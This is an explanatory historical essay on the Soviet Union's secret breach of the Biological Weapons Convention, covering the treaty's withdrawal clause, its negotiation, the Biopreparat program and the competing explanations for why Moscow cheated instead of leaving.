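# Why the Soviet Union secretly broke the Biological Weapons Convention instead of withdrawing from it

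## The treaty, its withdrawal clause and the Soviet program

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is a treaty whose members give up biological weapons, which are microbes and toxins meant to cause disease or death in people, animals or crops. It was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons of mass destruction. Governments began signing it in 1972, and it entered into force in 1975. Kiribati became its 189th member in May 2025, according to *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention* (Lele, 2025).

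The Soviet Union helped write the BWC and was one of its three depositaries, along with the United States and Britain. Depositaries keep a treaty's official papers and receive the ratifications of new members. The Soviet Union was also in breach of the treaty from the day it took effect. Moscow had approved a large expansion of its biological weapons program shortly before it signed, and it kept the program going, and denied having it, until the Soviet state collapsed. Leitenberg (2014), who co-wrote a book-length history of the program, writes in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that Moscow could maintain that position "only through decades of deception and blatant lying".

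Moscow's choice is puzzling because it had a lawful alternative. Any member may leave the BWC on three months' notice, for reasons that it judges for itself. The Soviet government never gave notice, and for more than sixteen years it risked exposure to stay in the treaty.

Moscow chose *covert noncompliance* over *open withdrawal*. Covert noncompliance means breaking a commitment in secret while still professing to keep it, and open withdrawal means ending the commitment publicly, by the procedure that the agreement provides. The BWC has a *withdrawal clause*, a provision that lets a party leave an agreement altogether, usually after a period of notice. It has no *escape clause*, which would let a party suspend some of its obligations for a time while remaining a member.

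### What the members promised

In Article I, the core of the treaty, each member promises never to develop, make, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins whose type and quantity have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" (U.S. Department of State, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological...*). The article also bans weapons and equipment designed to deliver such agents.

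The convention does not list forbidden microbes. Whether a culture is legal depends on its type, quantity and intended use, so a vaccine laboratory can lawfully hold the same organism that a weapons laboratory holds illegally. The treaty also permits defensive work and does not ban research. These provisions make a violation hard to recognise from outside, and a violator can readily claim that its work is peaceful or defensive.

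Article I begins with the words "never in any circumstances". The United Nations' *Report of the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament* (1971) records that Egypt, then still called the United Arab Republic, asked for that phrase, which it took from an earlier British draft. The American, British and Soviet delegations all told the Committee, the Geneva body that negotiated the text, that the treaty would continue to bind its members in wartime. So a member that felt threatened could not suspend its duties during a crisis, and its only options were to comply, withdraw or cheat.

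Article II required members to destroy their existing weapons, or divert them to peaceful uses, by 26 December 1975, nine months after the treaty entered into force. Canada and Morocco had wanted members to notify the depositaries once they had done this, but the final text does not require it. The Soviet and American delegations instead called on members to give notice voluntarily. The heads of American federal departments certified their compliance to the President in January 1976, but the Soviet Union kept its weapons.

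Article V commits members to consult and cooperate if one suspects another of a violation. If that fails, Article VI allows a member to complain to the United Nations Security Council, with whatever evidence it has, and obliges all members to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. But the Soviet Union was a permanent member of the Council and could veto an investigation of itself. According to Rissanen's history *The Biological Weapons Convention*, written around the end of 2002, no member lodged a complaint under Article VI in the treaty's first 27 years, although many states accused others of violations in other ways.

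Apart from this, the BWC has no way to verify that members comply, such as inspections or declarations. This was unusual even for its time. Tuzmukhamedov (2021), in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological...*, a note for the UN's legal library, compares it with other arms agreements of the period. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 relied on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Latin American nuclear-free zone had its own agency, and the American–Soviet agreements on strategic nuclear weapons relied on satellites, radar and seismic stations.

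### The way out

Under Article XIII, the treaty has unlimited duration, but a member may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject matter have jeopardised its "supreme interests". It must give all the other members and the Security Council three months' notice, including a statement of those events.

The withdrawing state makes the judgement alone, and the treaty provides no body to review it. *Interpreting the Withdrawal Clause in Arms Control Treaties* quotes the international lawyer Egon Schwelb, who accepted that such a clause is open to "auto-interpretation" by the parties but insisted that a state must still decide in good faith. Good faith is a legal limit, but no court was in a position to enforce it against a superpower. The wording of Article XIII would therefore not have stopped Moscow from withdrawing.

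If the Soviet Union had given notice of withdrawal, every rival government would have learned, three months before the obligation lapsed, that it wanted to be free to build biological weapons. Moscow would also have had to name an extraordinary event in the notice. The obvious candidate was an American violation, but according to Leitenberg, Soviet intelligence never found an offensive American program at any time between 1971 and 1992. Moscow could have alleged one anyway, though it would have had to do so in a formal document addressed to governments with every reason to examine the claim.

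The withdrawal clause came from earlier nuclear treaties and was not written with the Soviet program, or any other secret program, in mind. Its wording about supreme interests and its three months' notice date from the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Tuzmukhamedov points out that the BWC reproduces the later version from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which added requirements to notify the Security Council and give reasons. These additions made withdrawal somewhat more awkward than it had been under the test ban.

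By 1971 diplomats regarded such wording as standard, and negotiators copied it from one treaty to the next. The Geneva committee's report goes through the main articles of the BWC one at a time and records who asked for what, but it covers withdrawal in a single sentence, along with amendments, entry into force and the "formal clauses". In the report's passage on nuclear testing, the Egyptian delegation asks for "the traditional withdrawal clause" in a future test ban, apparently assuming everyone would know what that meant. As far as this record shows, no delegation argued that an easy exit would make members less inclined to cheat, or that it would weaken the treaty.

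No state is known to have used the withdrawal clause. Membership stood at 147 in December 2002, at 183 when Tuzmukhamedov wrote in January 2021, and at 189 in May 2025. Rising totals don't prove that no state left, but Tuzmukhamedov mentions no withdrawals when discussing Article XIII. South Africa, which ratified the convention in 1975 and began a secret program in 1981, also gave no notice of withdrawal. This makes it harder to explain the Soviet choice entirely by something peculiar to the Kremlin.

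### How the British investigation procedure disappeared

The BWC began with a British proposal in 1968 to separate biological from chemical weapons, which diplomats had always treated together, and to deal with the biological ones first. According to Zanders (2018), who traced the negotiation through the conference records in *The Meaning of 'Emergency Assistance'*, British officials started from the premise that strict verification was impossible because so much of the relevant equipment and knowledge has civilian uses. Fred Mulley, the minister in charge, told Parliament in July 1969 that no inspection in advance could guarantee that nobody was manufacturing such weapons illicitly (Hansard 1969).

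American officials at first strongly disliked the idea of a treaty without verification, and in 1968 they warned London that they would feel obliged to attack any proposal for one. Their position changed because on 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological warfare unconditionally, confined the American program to defensive research and ordered plans for disposing of the stocks. The summaries in the U.S. Department of State's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* show that he also decided to associate the United States with the British draft. The United States would now give up very little by joining a treaty, since it had already renounced what the treaty would forbid.

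The British draft of July 1969 contained no routine inspections. What it offered was investigation after a complaint, and it set out two procedures:

- A state that believed an enemy had attacked it with biological weapons could complain directly to the UN Secretary-General, who would investigate without delay and report to the Security Council.
- A state that suspected any other breach, secret production included, had to complain to the Security Council. The Secretary-General would investigate only if the Council asked for it.

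Mulley explained the difference. The victim of an attack would let investigators into its own territory, but a government accused of running a hidden factory might well refuse, so an investigation of that accusation could not be automatic.

For almost two years the Soviet Union opposed a separate treaty on biological weapons. It wanted one treaty for chemical and biological weapons together, and warned that a separate biological treaty might intensify the chemical arms race. On 30 March 1971, Moscow and its allies put forward their own draft, which covered only biological weapons and toxins. Michael Guhin of the National Security Council staff reported the change the same day to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, in *Shift in Soviet CBW Arms Control Position at Geneva*. Guhin thought Moscow was assuming, among other things, that the United States would soon ratify the Geneva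 Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. He wrote that the Soviet draft looked very similar to the British one on first reading.

The Soviet draft had no explicit ban on use, no role for the Secretary-General and no promise of help for the victim of an attack. Members could only take a complaint of a breach to the Security Council and ask for its "consideration". The Soviet delegate, Alexei Roshchin, argued that a ban on possession made a ban on use unnecessary, because no state could use weapons it did not have. That argument holds as long as every member obeys the ban on possession, which is what a complaints procedure is meant to check.

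British diplomats saw the gap at once. On 6 April their ambassador, Henry Hainworth, called the procedure for complaints of use "probably the most effective deterrent against non-observance" in the British text. On 22 April Lord Lothian, a minister, went further and called it the most important such deterrent in any proposal yet made on biological warfare. But in the same speech he said he did not wish to make the Secretary-General's role an issue of principle, which was a fairly clear signal that Britain would bargain it away.

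Other countries shared the worry. The Nigerian delegate said that a permanent member of the Security Council might use its veto to delay or prevent an investigation. The Netherlands proposed that experts establish the facts before the complaining state decided whether to go to the Council. Argentina, Brazil, Italy, Sweden and eventually Japan also wanted to separate fact-finding from political judgement. None of these proposals got into the treaty. On 5 August the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts without the British procedure. Britain apparently declined at first to co-sponsor the text, judging by a *Financial Times* headline from the next day listed in CBW Events' bibliography, *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations*. By 28 September it was co-sponsoring a revised version, which included a promise of assistance to victims, now Article VII. When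 a member of Parliament asked in November whether the government would try to restore the automatic investigation, the minister Joseph Godber replied that the draft was "the best available compromise in the circumstances" (Hansard, 1971) and that reopening it could put the treaty at risk.

Even if the British draft had become law unchanged, Moscow could have blocked an inquiry into its laboratories. The draft provided for automatic investigation only at the scene of an alleged attack. A complaint about a secret factory would have gone to the Security Council, as it does under Article VI today. Zanders reads the resolution that Britain drafted to accompany its treaty as an attempt to keep permanent members from using their vetoes. The resolution would have declared the Council ready to consider complaints urgently, but it would not have obliged any member to vote for an investigation. Leitenberg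 therefore overstates the change when he writes that the American–Soviet text deleted the British draft's "onsite verification provisions". He is right that it also deleted a ban on research, since the British draft forbade research aimed at production.

Lothian argued that investigating the use of biological weapons would also discourage secret production, because a government that could not hope to use its weapons undetected would see little point in making them. This might deter a state considering a small, deniable attack. It is much less likely to deter a state preparing for general war with the United States, because a government fighting such a war would have little reason to worry about the Secretary-General's report. By Leitenberg's account, the Soviet standby factories were intended for a war of this kind.

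Officials in Washington thought it unlikely that the Soviet Union would accept any on-site verification for chemical or biological weapons, according to Cross and Klotz in *Perspectives on the Biological Weapons Convention*. James Leonard, who led the American delegation, called the resulting treaty a "gentleman's agreement". Cross and Klotz add that this seemed tolerable because most governments had come to believe that biological weapons had no military use in the nuclear age, which made them easy to renounce. The Western side thus gave up a deterrent of modest value for a treaty that it expected to have no drawbacks. It wrongly assumed that Moscow also thought the weapons useless.

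### A program older than the treaty

The Soviet Union had been working on biological weapons for more than four decades when it signed the BWC. The main dates of the program and the treaty are as follows.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1928 | The Soviet Union starts its biological weapons program |
| 25 November 1969 | Nixon renounces biological weapons; the United States destroys its stocks in 1971 and 1972 |
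| 30 March 1971 | Moscow agrees to a separate treaty on biological weapons |
| End of 1971 | The Central Committee of the Communist Party, under Leonid Brezhnev, approves a massive expansion of the program |
| 16 December 1971 | The UN General Assembly commends the text of the BWC by 110 votes to none |
| 10 April 1972 | The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union sign |
| 26 March 1975 | The BWC enters into force |
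| 26 December 1975 | The deadline for destroying existing weapons passes |
| 1992 | Boris Yeltsin, president of Russia, admits that the program existed |

Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities in the expanded program, besides a military testing site on an island in the Aral Sea. The facilities belonged to the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, and to Biopreparat, a new and nominally civilian body. The 15th Directorate of the General Staff directed the program after 1972. The Military-Industrial Commission, which coordinated Soviet arms production, and a small group of senior members of the Academy of Sciences also helped to sustain it. At least seven or eight of the plants were standby factories, intended to begin production within a year of an order, in anticipation of a major war. Their combined capacity was thousands of tons.

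The Central Committee approved the program, which drew people and money from several ministries, so a few officers could not have hidden it from their own government at the start. The arrangement did make the program easier to hide from everyone else, because Biopreparat could pass for a civilian organisation and a standby factory did not need to hold any weapons in peacetime.

Soviet leaders decided to violate the Biological Weapons Convention before they signed it. When they approved the expansion of the Soviet program at the end of 1971, negotiators in Geneva had already settled the treaty's text, and the signing ceremony was still some months away. The leaders therefore knew what the treaty would forbid. This order of events rules out one natural explanation of the violation, that Moscow joined sincerely, found some years later that its security had worsened, and cheated because leaving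 would be embarrassing. Withdrawal clauses exist for governments in roughly that position, since they cover extraordinary events that are supposed to arise after a government joins.

The Soviet Union could have stayed out of the treaty, as France and China initially did without much trouble. France abstained in the General Assembly, partly because it thought the international controls inadequate, and passed its own law against biological weapons in June 1972. China refused to sign and denounced the treaty as a "sham". Both had joined by the 1986 review conference. Even after signing, the Soviet Union had almost three years in which it could have decided not to ratify, without giving notice or reasons. American ratification was held up in the Senate until December 1974, so a Soviet delay would not have stood out for most of that time.

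Unlike France or China, however, the Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositaries. Article XIV required ratification by 22 governments, including all three depositaries, so if the Soviet Union had stayed out, the BWC could not have entered into force unless the other governments rewrote it. The United States would have remained bound only by Nixon's declaration, which a later president could reverse.

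The second option was to join the treaty and later withdraw, which the Soviet Union could have done at any time from 26 March 1975 until it dissolved. The treaty would have remained in force for the other members, including the United States, unless they also withdrew. But withdrawal required the public notice, which would have led Western governments to ask what the Soviet Union was about to build or had already built. By then an honest answer would have included a program that had been growing since before the Soviet Union signed the treaty.

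The third option was to join the treaty and cheat. The treaty would then legally bind the United States while the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own program. The risk was exposure, but in 1972 Soviet leaders had little reason to think it likely, because the treaty provided for no inspections and they could veto any formal inquiry in the Security Council.

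## What former insiders say about the decision to build in secret

No participant in the Soviet decision of 1969–1971 is known to have described it honestly in public. Leonid Brezhnev died in 1982. Yuri Ovchinnikov, the biochemist who argued for an expanded program, died in 1988, and General Yefim Smirnov, who ran it, died in 1989. Russia did not admit to the program until 1992, and it still keeps the documents secret. The surviving accounts come from lower-ranking people, mostly Biopreparat scientists who heard about the decision from colleagues, sometimes years later.

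The largest collection of testimony from former insiders is Leitenberg and Zilinskas's 2012 history, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. The book draws on interviews with about a dozen scientists from the program and on dozens of other sources, according to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Carus (2014), in a review also titled *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, describes the interviewees as mostly bench scientists and their managers.

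Zilinskas (2016) revisits the decision in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, but concedes that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to hear about high-level decisions. Much of what they knew about the planning came from military scientists who let information slip at work or over a drink.

Soviet secrecy also misled people inside the program. Zilinskas (2006) explains in *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* that every secret activity had a "legend", a cover story that presented it as peaceful or defensive, and that most of the scientists, engineers and technicians did not know the ultimate purpose of their work. Their testimony is good evidence of what the laboratories did and what officials told the staff, but much weaker evidence of what Brezhnev and his generals said to one another.

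### How Ovchinnikov and Smirnov made the case

In the late 1960s Soviet biology was still recovering from Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics and persuaded Stalin, and later Nikita Khrushchev, to suppress it. Lysenko kept his power until Khrushchev fell in 1964. As a result, most Soviet microbiologists did not understand molecular biology when Western researchers were learning to cut and recombine DNA.

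Ovchinnikov was unusually well placed to do something about this. He had joined the Communist Party at 28 and become a full member of the Academy of Sciences at about 36. In the early 1970s he was one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, and he also advised the Military-Industrial Commission. Zilinskas thinks he concluded that the quickest way to get money for genetics was to promote its military uses and warn that the Pentagon would probably exploit them. Ovchinnikov supposedly said that the Central Committee would never pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas acknowledges that the remark may be apocryphal, and the *Wall Street Journal* printed a different version in 1984, with vaccines instead of drugs and a virus instead of a weapon.

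Vladimir Pasechnik, the program's first defector, said that Ovchinnikov put his case to the Central Committee in a memorandum in 1970 or early 1971. Pasechnik never read it but heard about it from friends in the Academy, who told him that Ovchinnikov had modelled it on a physicist's 1938 memorandum urging Stalin to acquire nuclear weapons. Some detail was garbled in the retelling, because Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission only in December 1938.

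In *Biohazard*, Alibek and Handelman (1999) tell a similar story about the generals. Ken Alibek, first deputy chief of Biopreparat from 1988 to 1992, writes that the generals wanted weapons that exploded, not germs that nobody could see, and that few of them knew how much biological work the country was already doing. By his account, Ovchinnikov won them over by arguing that it was dangerous to be behind the West in anything, and was soon giving Brezhnev and his aides private lectures on genetics. But Alibek joined the program in 1975 and saw Ovchinnikov only once, at a large meeting, so he is also reporting hearsay. Leitenberg warned in a talk that "some of Alibek is right, some is not", according to Wellerstein's (2012) notes, *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

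Two people who were not defectors confirm the core of the story, that Ovchinnikov won the Soviet leadership's support. The American geneticist Joshua Lederberg met Ovchinnikov in Moscow in June 1985 and noted that Ovchinnikov had obtained Brezhnev's personal backing to modernise Soviet biology. Ovchinnikov mentioned only medicine and agriculture, as one would expect. In 2013 Vadim Ivanov, then director of Ovchinnikov's old institute, told a Russian newspaper that Ovchinnikov had convinced the leadership of the need for work on "biosecurity", and that three decrees followed, in 1973, 1981 and 1985.

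Ovchinnikov's influence is fairly well established, but his motives are less so. Several scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that he had no personal interest in weapons and wanted the political power and the funds. They may be right, but the belief is also comforting to former weapons scientists because it lets them see the program as a ruse to fund good biology.

Ovchinnikov also needed a military sponsor and found one in Smirnov. Smirnov was an army doctor who had run the military medical service during the Second World War and had been Minister of Health under Stalin. From the 1950s he headed the General Staff directorate responsible for biological weapons. Igor Domaradskij, a Biopreparat scientist who later wrote a memoir, called him "our apologist for biological warfare".

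According to Domaradskij, Smirnov's program was so unproductive by the late 1960s that the military command considered ending it. One faction in the Ministry of Defence thought that the growing nuclear arsenal made biological weapons unnecessary, and Nixon's renunciation of them in November 1969 may have strengthened its case. Genetic engineering gave Smirnov an answer to these critics, because he could blame past failures on old methods and argue that the Americans might get the new ones first.

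Zilinskas believes that Smirnov told his colleagues the United States had lied about closing its program and moved the work to companies and universities. Zilinskas's account is conjecture, but such a claim would have sounded plausible. The US Army later told Congress that before 1969 it had placed 288 biological warfare contracts with 73 educational institutions and 440 with 181 industrial firms.

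### Who took the decision, and when

Under Brezhnev, the Politburo left most military questions to the Ministry of Defence and its General Staff. The evidence for this comes from interviews with Soviet planners that John Hines and two colleagues collected between 1990 and 1993. Zilinskas relies heavily on these interviews. General Andrian Danilevich, a senior General Staff strategist, told Hines that Brezhnev was "very weak" in military decision-making and trembled when an exercise required him to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Brezhnev gave the defence minister, Marshal Grechko, a free hand to decide what forces the country needed. Vitaly Tsygichko, an analyst at an Academy institute, said that the Politburo never seriously challenged the military's requests.

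Zilinskas infers that the General Staff also made the decision on genetics and weapons. This is a reasonable inference, but it is based on evidence about other kinds of weapons. About 90% of what Hines's witnesses said concerned nuclear forces, and Zilinskas notes that the words "biology" and "biological" do not appear in the two volumes.

Brezhnev's approval still mattered a great deal. Once he was known to favour something, officials understood that "there is an opinion" and carried it out without asking questions. Zilinskas writes that the Politburo probably delegated the decision, but later in the same paper he writes that the Politburo made it. In his 2006 article, he had written that the Politburo ordered the expansion at about the time it decided to sign the BWC. Most likely the scientists and the military designed the program and the party leadership approved it. If so, the same small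 group of leaders approved both the treaty and the program that violated it.

The accounts also disagree about dates. Leitenberg puts the Central Committee's approval at the end of 1971. Zilinskas describes a top-secret edict of 1971 that gave priority to military biotechnology and ordered the creation of Biopreparat. But Alibek says that Ovchinnikov approached the Ministry of Defence in 1972 and that Brezhnev signed the decree in 1973, and Ivanov's list of decrees also starts in 1973. These dates may mark successive steps, since Zilinskas cites a ministry order of January 1973 and a Central Committee decision of June 1973 that set up the 15th Directorate.

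If Alibek's date for the original decision were right, Soviet leaders would have approved the program after signing the BWC but about two years before it bound them, when they could still have refused to ratify it. The later date weakens the charge that they signed in bad faith, but they still ratified the treaty in bad faith.

Very few people could have pointed out the contradiction. Zilinskas thinks only a handful of officers, even in the General Staff, knew about the old program or the plan to expand it. Secrecy was stricter than for nuclear weapons because this program was about to become illegal. Some of the bodies that normally reviewed new weapons, such as the party's Defence Industry Department, probably had no say.

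### Zilinskas's six factors

Zilinskas concludes that six factors lay behind the decision:

1. The program that had existed since 1928 gave the advocates of genetic engineering an institutional base.
2. A large civilian microbiology industry provided a believable cover for Biopreparat.
3. Influential scientists persuaded Brezhnev and other Politburo members that the country needed the new techniques, and used the military argument because it worked best.
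4. The armed forces had ample money and habitually copied new Western military technology.
5. The General Staff's assessment of the "correlation of forces", the Soviet term for the overall balance between rival powers, favoured acquiring the weapons. It considered the United States ahead in strategic arms, and China had fought Soviet troops on the border in 1969.
6. The program would probably stay secret, which would allow Moscow to surprise its enemies while appearing to comply with the treaty.

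Zilinskas adds, in discussing the fourth factor, that there was probably no opposition within the General Staff. This is hard to reconcile with the sceptical faction he describes earlier in the paper, unless Smirnov had completely won over its members.

Most of these factors explain why Moscow wanted the weapons. The civilian cover and the prospect of secrecy also explain why it expected to get away with building them. But Zilinskas compares a secret program with no program, or with weapons held openly. He does not ask why a government that wanted the weapons would stay in a treaty it was free to leave. A good explanation has to show why cheating looked better than both complying and leaving, and several popular explanations address only one of these comparisons.

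### Technological surprise

Zilinskas argues that secrecy was central to the military case, because an enemy that does not know about a weapon will not prepare a defence against it. On this reasoning, secret weapons would shift the balance in Moscow's favour and leave the Soviet Union better placed than the United States to recover after a nuclear war.

The *value of secrecy* is the extra advantage that a forbidden capability gives when rivals do not know of it and so do not respond. It explains why the Soviet Union neither complied with the convention nor withdrew from it. Compliance would have left it without such weapons, and a withdrawal notice would have prompted Western governments to improve their defences.

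Nobody outside Russia knows what the weapons were for. Leitenberg found no Soviet system that could deliver them to the continental United States, apart from Alaska, so it would be odd if the plan centred on an American catastrophe. Many of the scientists he and Zilinskas interviewed said the target was China, but according to Wellerstein, Leitenberg told an audience in 2012 that the Soviets were apparently not thinking of using the weapons on the Chinese. The scientists were all guessing, because none had the clearance to know. Carus finds it hard to believe that such a massive program had such limited military capabilities, and suspects that important parts of it remain unknown.

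Keeping biological weapons secret to preserve surprise also meant giving up deterrence, because a government can't frighten an enemy with a weapon it denies having. The Soviet military understood this in the case of chemical weapons, which no treaty then forbade it to possess. According to Zilinskas, Soviet deception led American officials to believe that Moscow was ahead in chemical weapons, although the Soviet military gave them only a minor role in its plans. Surprise may partly explain why Moscow exaggerated its chemical arsenal and hid its biological one, but the more obvious reason is that admitting to biological weapons would have been far more embarrassing.

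### Détente and a peaceful image

The embarrassment was much older than the BWC. On 22 February 1938 Marshal Kliment Voroshilov, the head of the armed forces, said in a speech that if enemies used gas or bacteria against the Soviet Union, "we are prepared—fully prepared—to use them also". Zilinskas writes that the Kremlin regarded this as a gross indiscretion. Voroshilov could safely have claimed a right to reply in kind, but he had implied that the Soviet Union already had the weapons, while Soviet propaganda held that only ruthless capitalist states did.

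He had not admitted to any violation. As NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* points out, the Geneva Protocol banned only the use of biological weapons. So for more than forty years, the Soviet Union hid a program it could lawfully have announced. This counts against any theory that the secrecy began with the treaty or with genetic engineering.

By the 1970s the government had even more reason to protect this image. From 1949 it had run a campaign falsely accusing the United States of using biological weapons around the world, most famously in Korea. Then in June 1975 the Soviet representative told the disarmament conference in Geneva that his country had never had an offensive program and had no stocks to destroy. Withdrawing after that would have raised doubts about whether he had told the truth.

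Moscow also wanted economic help from the West. In 1971 Brezhnev reportedly told the Politburo that communists had to cooperate with capitalist countries for the time being because the Soviet Union needed their credit, agriculture and technology. He reportedly added that the military programs would continue in the meantime, and that by the mid-1980s the Soviet Union could return to a more aggressive policy. Zilinskas takes the statement from an article published by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, so it came to him through an American source. If it is accurate, it is the closest these accounts come to a Soviet leader describing the general strategy that the biological program was part of.

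Détente, Brezhnev's effort to ease relations with Washington, is a strong explanation of why Moscow preferred cheating to leaving. The benefits of being thought compliant included a reputation for peacefulness and better access to Western trade. Leaving would have put these at risk immediately, whereas cheating did so only if someone found out.

Détente does not explain why Moscow cheated instead of complying, because complying would have brought the same benefits without any risk of exposure. Zilinskas suggests that Brezhnev faced internal opposition to détente, and that a large new weapons program would have shown his critics he still meant to gain the upper hand. But the program could reassure only critics who were allowed to know about it, and very few were.

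### Suspicion of the United States

All the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had attended briefings at which KGB officers told them that the United States was developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union therefore had to do the same. Some thought the briefings were a crude appeal to patriotism, but Alibek believed what he heard. In 1975 a KGB officer told him that both countries had signed an international treaty banning these weapons, but added, "we believe that the Americans are lying." The conversation lasted five minutes, and Alibek writes that no official ever raised ethics with him again.

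These briefings are evidence of how the program's managers justified the work to new recruits, but not of what the Politburo believed in 1971. Zilinskas thinks that the heads of the KGB and of the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, must have known from raw reports that the Americans had really closed their program. But the GRU routinely exaggerated American capabilities to help the military win funding, and Politburo members had no independent way to check its claims.

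Some of the evidence for Soviet suspicion is too late to explain the decision. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres, and complained that his visit had been superficial. By then the Central Committee had probably approved the expansion. Zilinskas also says that Smirnov would "undoubtedly" have seen two articles on American interest in new kinds of biological weapon. One appeared in an American army journal in November 1970 and could have influenced him. The other, by two retired Soviet generals, came out in 1977, too late to have prompted a decision taken by 1971, though it may record what officers had been saying for years.

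From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological work. After Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, they also sent messages through a double agent claiming that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive program. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, identifies the agent as Dmitri Polyakov, a GRU general who was working for the Americans. According to Leitenberg, the National Security Council and the CIA learned of the messages only in early 1971, and the messages had stopped by the middle of that year. They were hard to correct because, as Wellerstein remarks, the Soviets would hardly have believed an American announcement that part of Moscow's intelligence was fabricated.

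The false messages reached Moscow while Ovchinnikov and Smirnov were making their case. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the operation "a horrendous mistake" in their book. The Federation of American Scientists summarises their view as that it may have reinforced an existing belief that the Americans had never stopped. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) also quotes them as writing that the deception "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet anthrax work.

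Two years later Leitenberg told Congress that the operation had not affected the decision to violate the convention. He based this on interviews with former Politburo staff, Foreign Ministry officials, and senior scientists and managers in the program. He also had Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992, which never mention the American claims, though he acknowledged that the papers did not show whether the deception had any influence.

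The two positions are compatible, because false reports can deepen a suspicion, or inflate one project, without changing the main decision. Still, Leitenberg concludes more firmly than his evidence allows that the operation had no effect. The papers date from fifteen years or more after the event, and he does not say that any of his interviewees took part in the deliberations of 1971. A better reason to doubt that the operation was decisive is that the Soviet leadership was already reacting to American work before the operation began sending messages about a secret program. Garthoff describes a top-secret decree of August 1967 that reviewed evidence of an extensive American chemical and biological program and called for corresponding Soviet preparations. He could not obtain the decree, but found a reference to it in an index of the closed Central Committee files. The United States did have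 such a program in 1967, although the earlier deceptions may have made it look more successful than it was.

Suspicion of the United States explains why a government might cheat instead of complying, since no government wants to be the only one keeping its word. It explains much less well why Moscow stayed in the treaty, since an American violation was the obvious ground to cite in a withdrawal notice. Moscow might have held back because its most specific evidence came from a secret agent, and publishing it could have exposed what the GRU took to be a valuable source. No witness says that anyone raised this concern.

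### Low risk, momentum and officials kept in the dark

Zilinskas counts the low risk of detection among his six factors. Besides its civilian cover, Biopreparat used a real Soviet program of protection against biological attack, code-named Problem 5, as a second cover. According to his 2006 article, if a local official became curious about an institute, its staff would tell him that the work was defensive and therefore secret.

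The low risk of exposure made cheating more attractive relative to both complying and withdrawing. If Brezhnev had expected to be caught within a year, cheating would have gained him little and caused a worse scandal. But the low risk doesn't explain why Soviet leaders wanted the weapons in the first place. Zilinskas infers the Soviet estimate of the risk from the circumstances and cites no Soviet document or witness for it.

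Institutional momentum is another common explanation. Wellerstein raises the possibility that the program was "bureaucracy run amok", with scientists and generals eager to keep the money coming, but says this does not really hold up. For 1971 he seems to be right. The old program was stagnating, and its superiors had considered closing it but instead approved an expensive expansion with new institutions. Momentum is more persuasive as an explanation for later years, when tens of thousands of people depended on the work. It would also have favoured cheating over withdrawal, because the program could continue without any new decision, while withdrawal required someone senior to propose it and sign a public document.

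The last explanation is that the diplomats did not know what the military was doing. The government would then have had two conflicting policies without the Foreign Ministry knowing. This fits the extreme compartmentalisation that Zilinskas describes. It would also explain why nobody drafted a withdrawal notice, because the officers who ran the program were not responsible for treaties and the officials who understood the treaty did not know that the country needed to leave it.

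However, Zilinskas offers no direct evidence of what the Soviet negotiators in Geneva knew. Their ignorance could not be the whole explanation if the Politburo approved the treaty and the program at about the same time. Judging by Alibek's briefing, the people running the program also knew what the treaty said. Ignorance among diplomats can help explain why Moscow never considered leaving the treaty, but not why it wanted the weapons.

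Several of these explanations together fit the testimony best. In this account, the Soviet Union decided to build because Ovchinnikov lobbied for it, Smirnov needed to save his program and the military feared falling behind. It stayed in the treaty while building because it benefited from détente, had long been reluctant to admit having such weapons and valued surprise. The low risk of exposure made doing both look acceptable. Many witnesses support the reasons for building, though most of them repeat what others told them. The reasons for staying in the treaty are largely inferred from Soviet interests, because no witness heard the leaders weigh that choice.

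### Whether anyone discussed withdrawal

No insider quoted in Zilinskas's paper or Leitenberg's testimony reports that anyone in Moscow discussed leaving the BWC, and neither does Alibek in his account of how the program was founded. Zilinskas never mentions the withdrawal clause. He comes closest when he observes that secrecy meant giving up the deterrent value of openly possessing the weapons, and adds that open possession "was not an option after Moscow signed the BWC".

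This is legally wrong, because the Soviet Union could still have declined to ratify the treaty or withdrawn from it later. It could then legally have held the weapons openly, as the United States had done until 1969, subject only to the Geneva Protocol's restrictions on their use. Soviet leaders evidently preferred to remain in the treaty.

Zilinskas may mean that open possession was politically impossible, which is easier to defend. Withdrawal would have freed only the Soviet Union from the treaty, yet it might have given an American president a reason to abandon Nixon's policy and start building biological weapons again. It would also have damaged détente. Moscow would have gained little deterrence beyond what its nuclear weapons already provided, as sceptics in the Ministry of Defence had argued when they questioned the need for biological weapons at all. These are good reasons to reject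 withdrawal, but they don't show that the Soviet government considered it.

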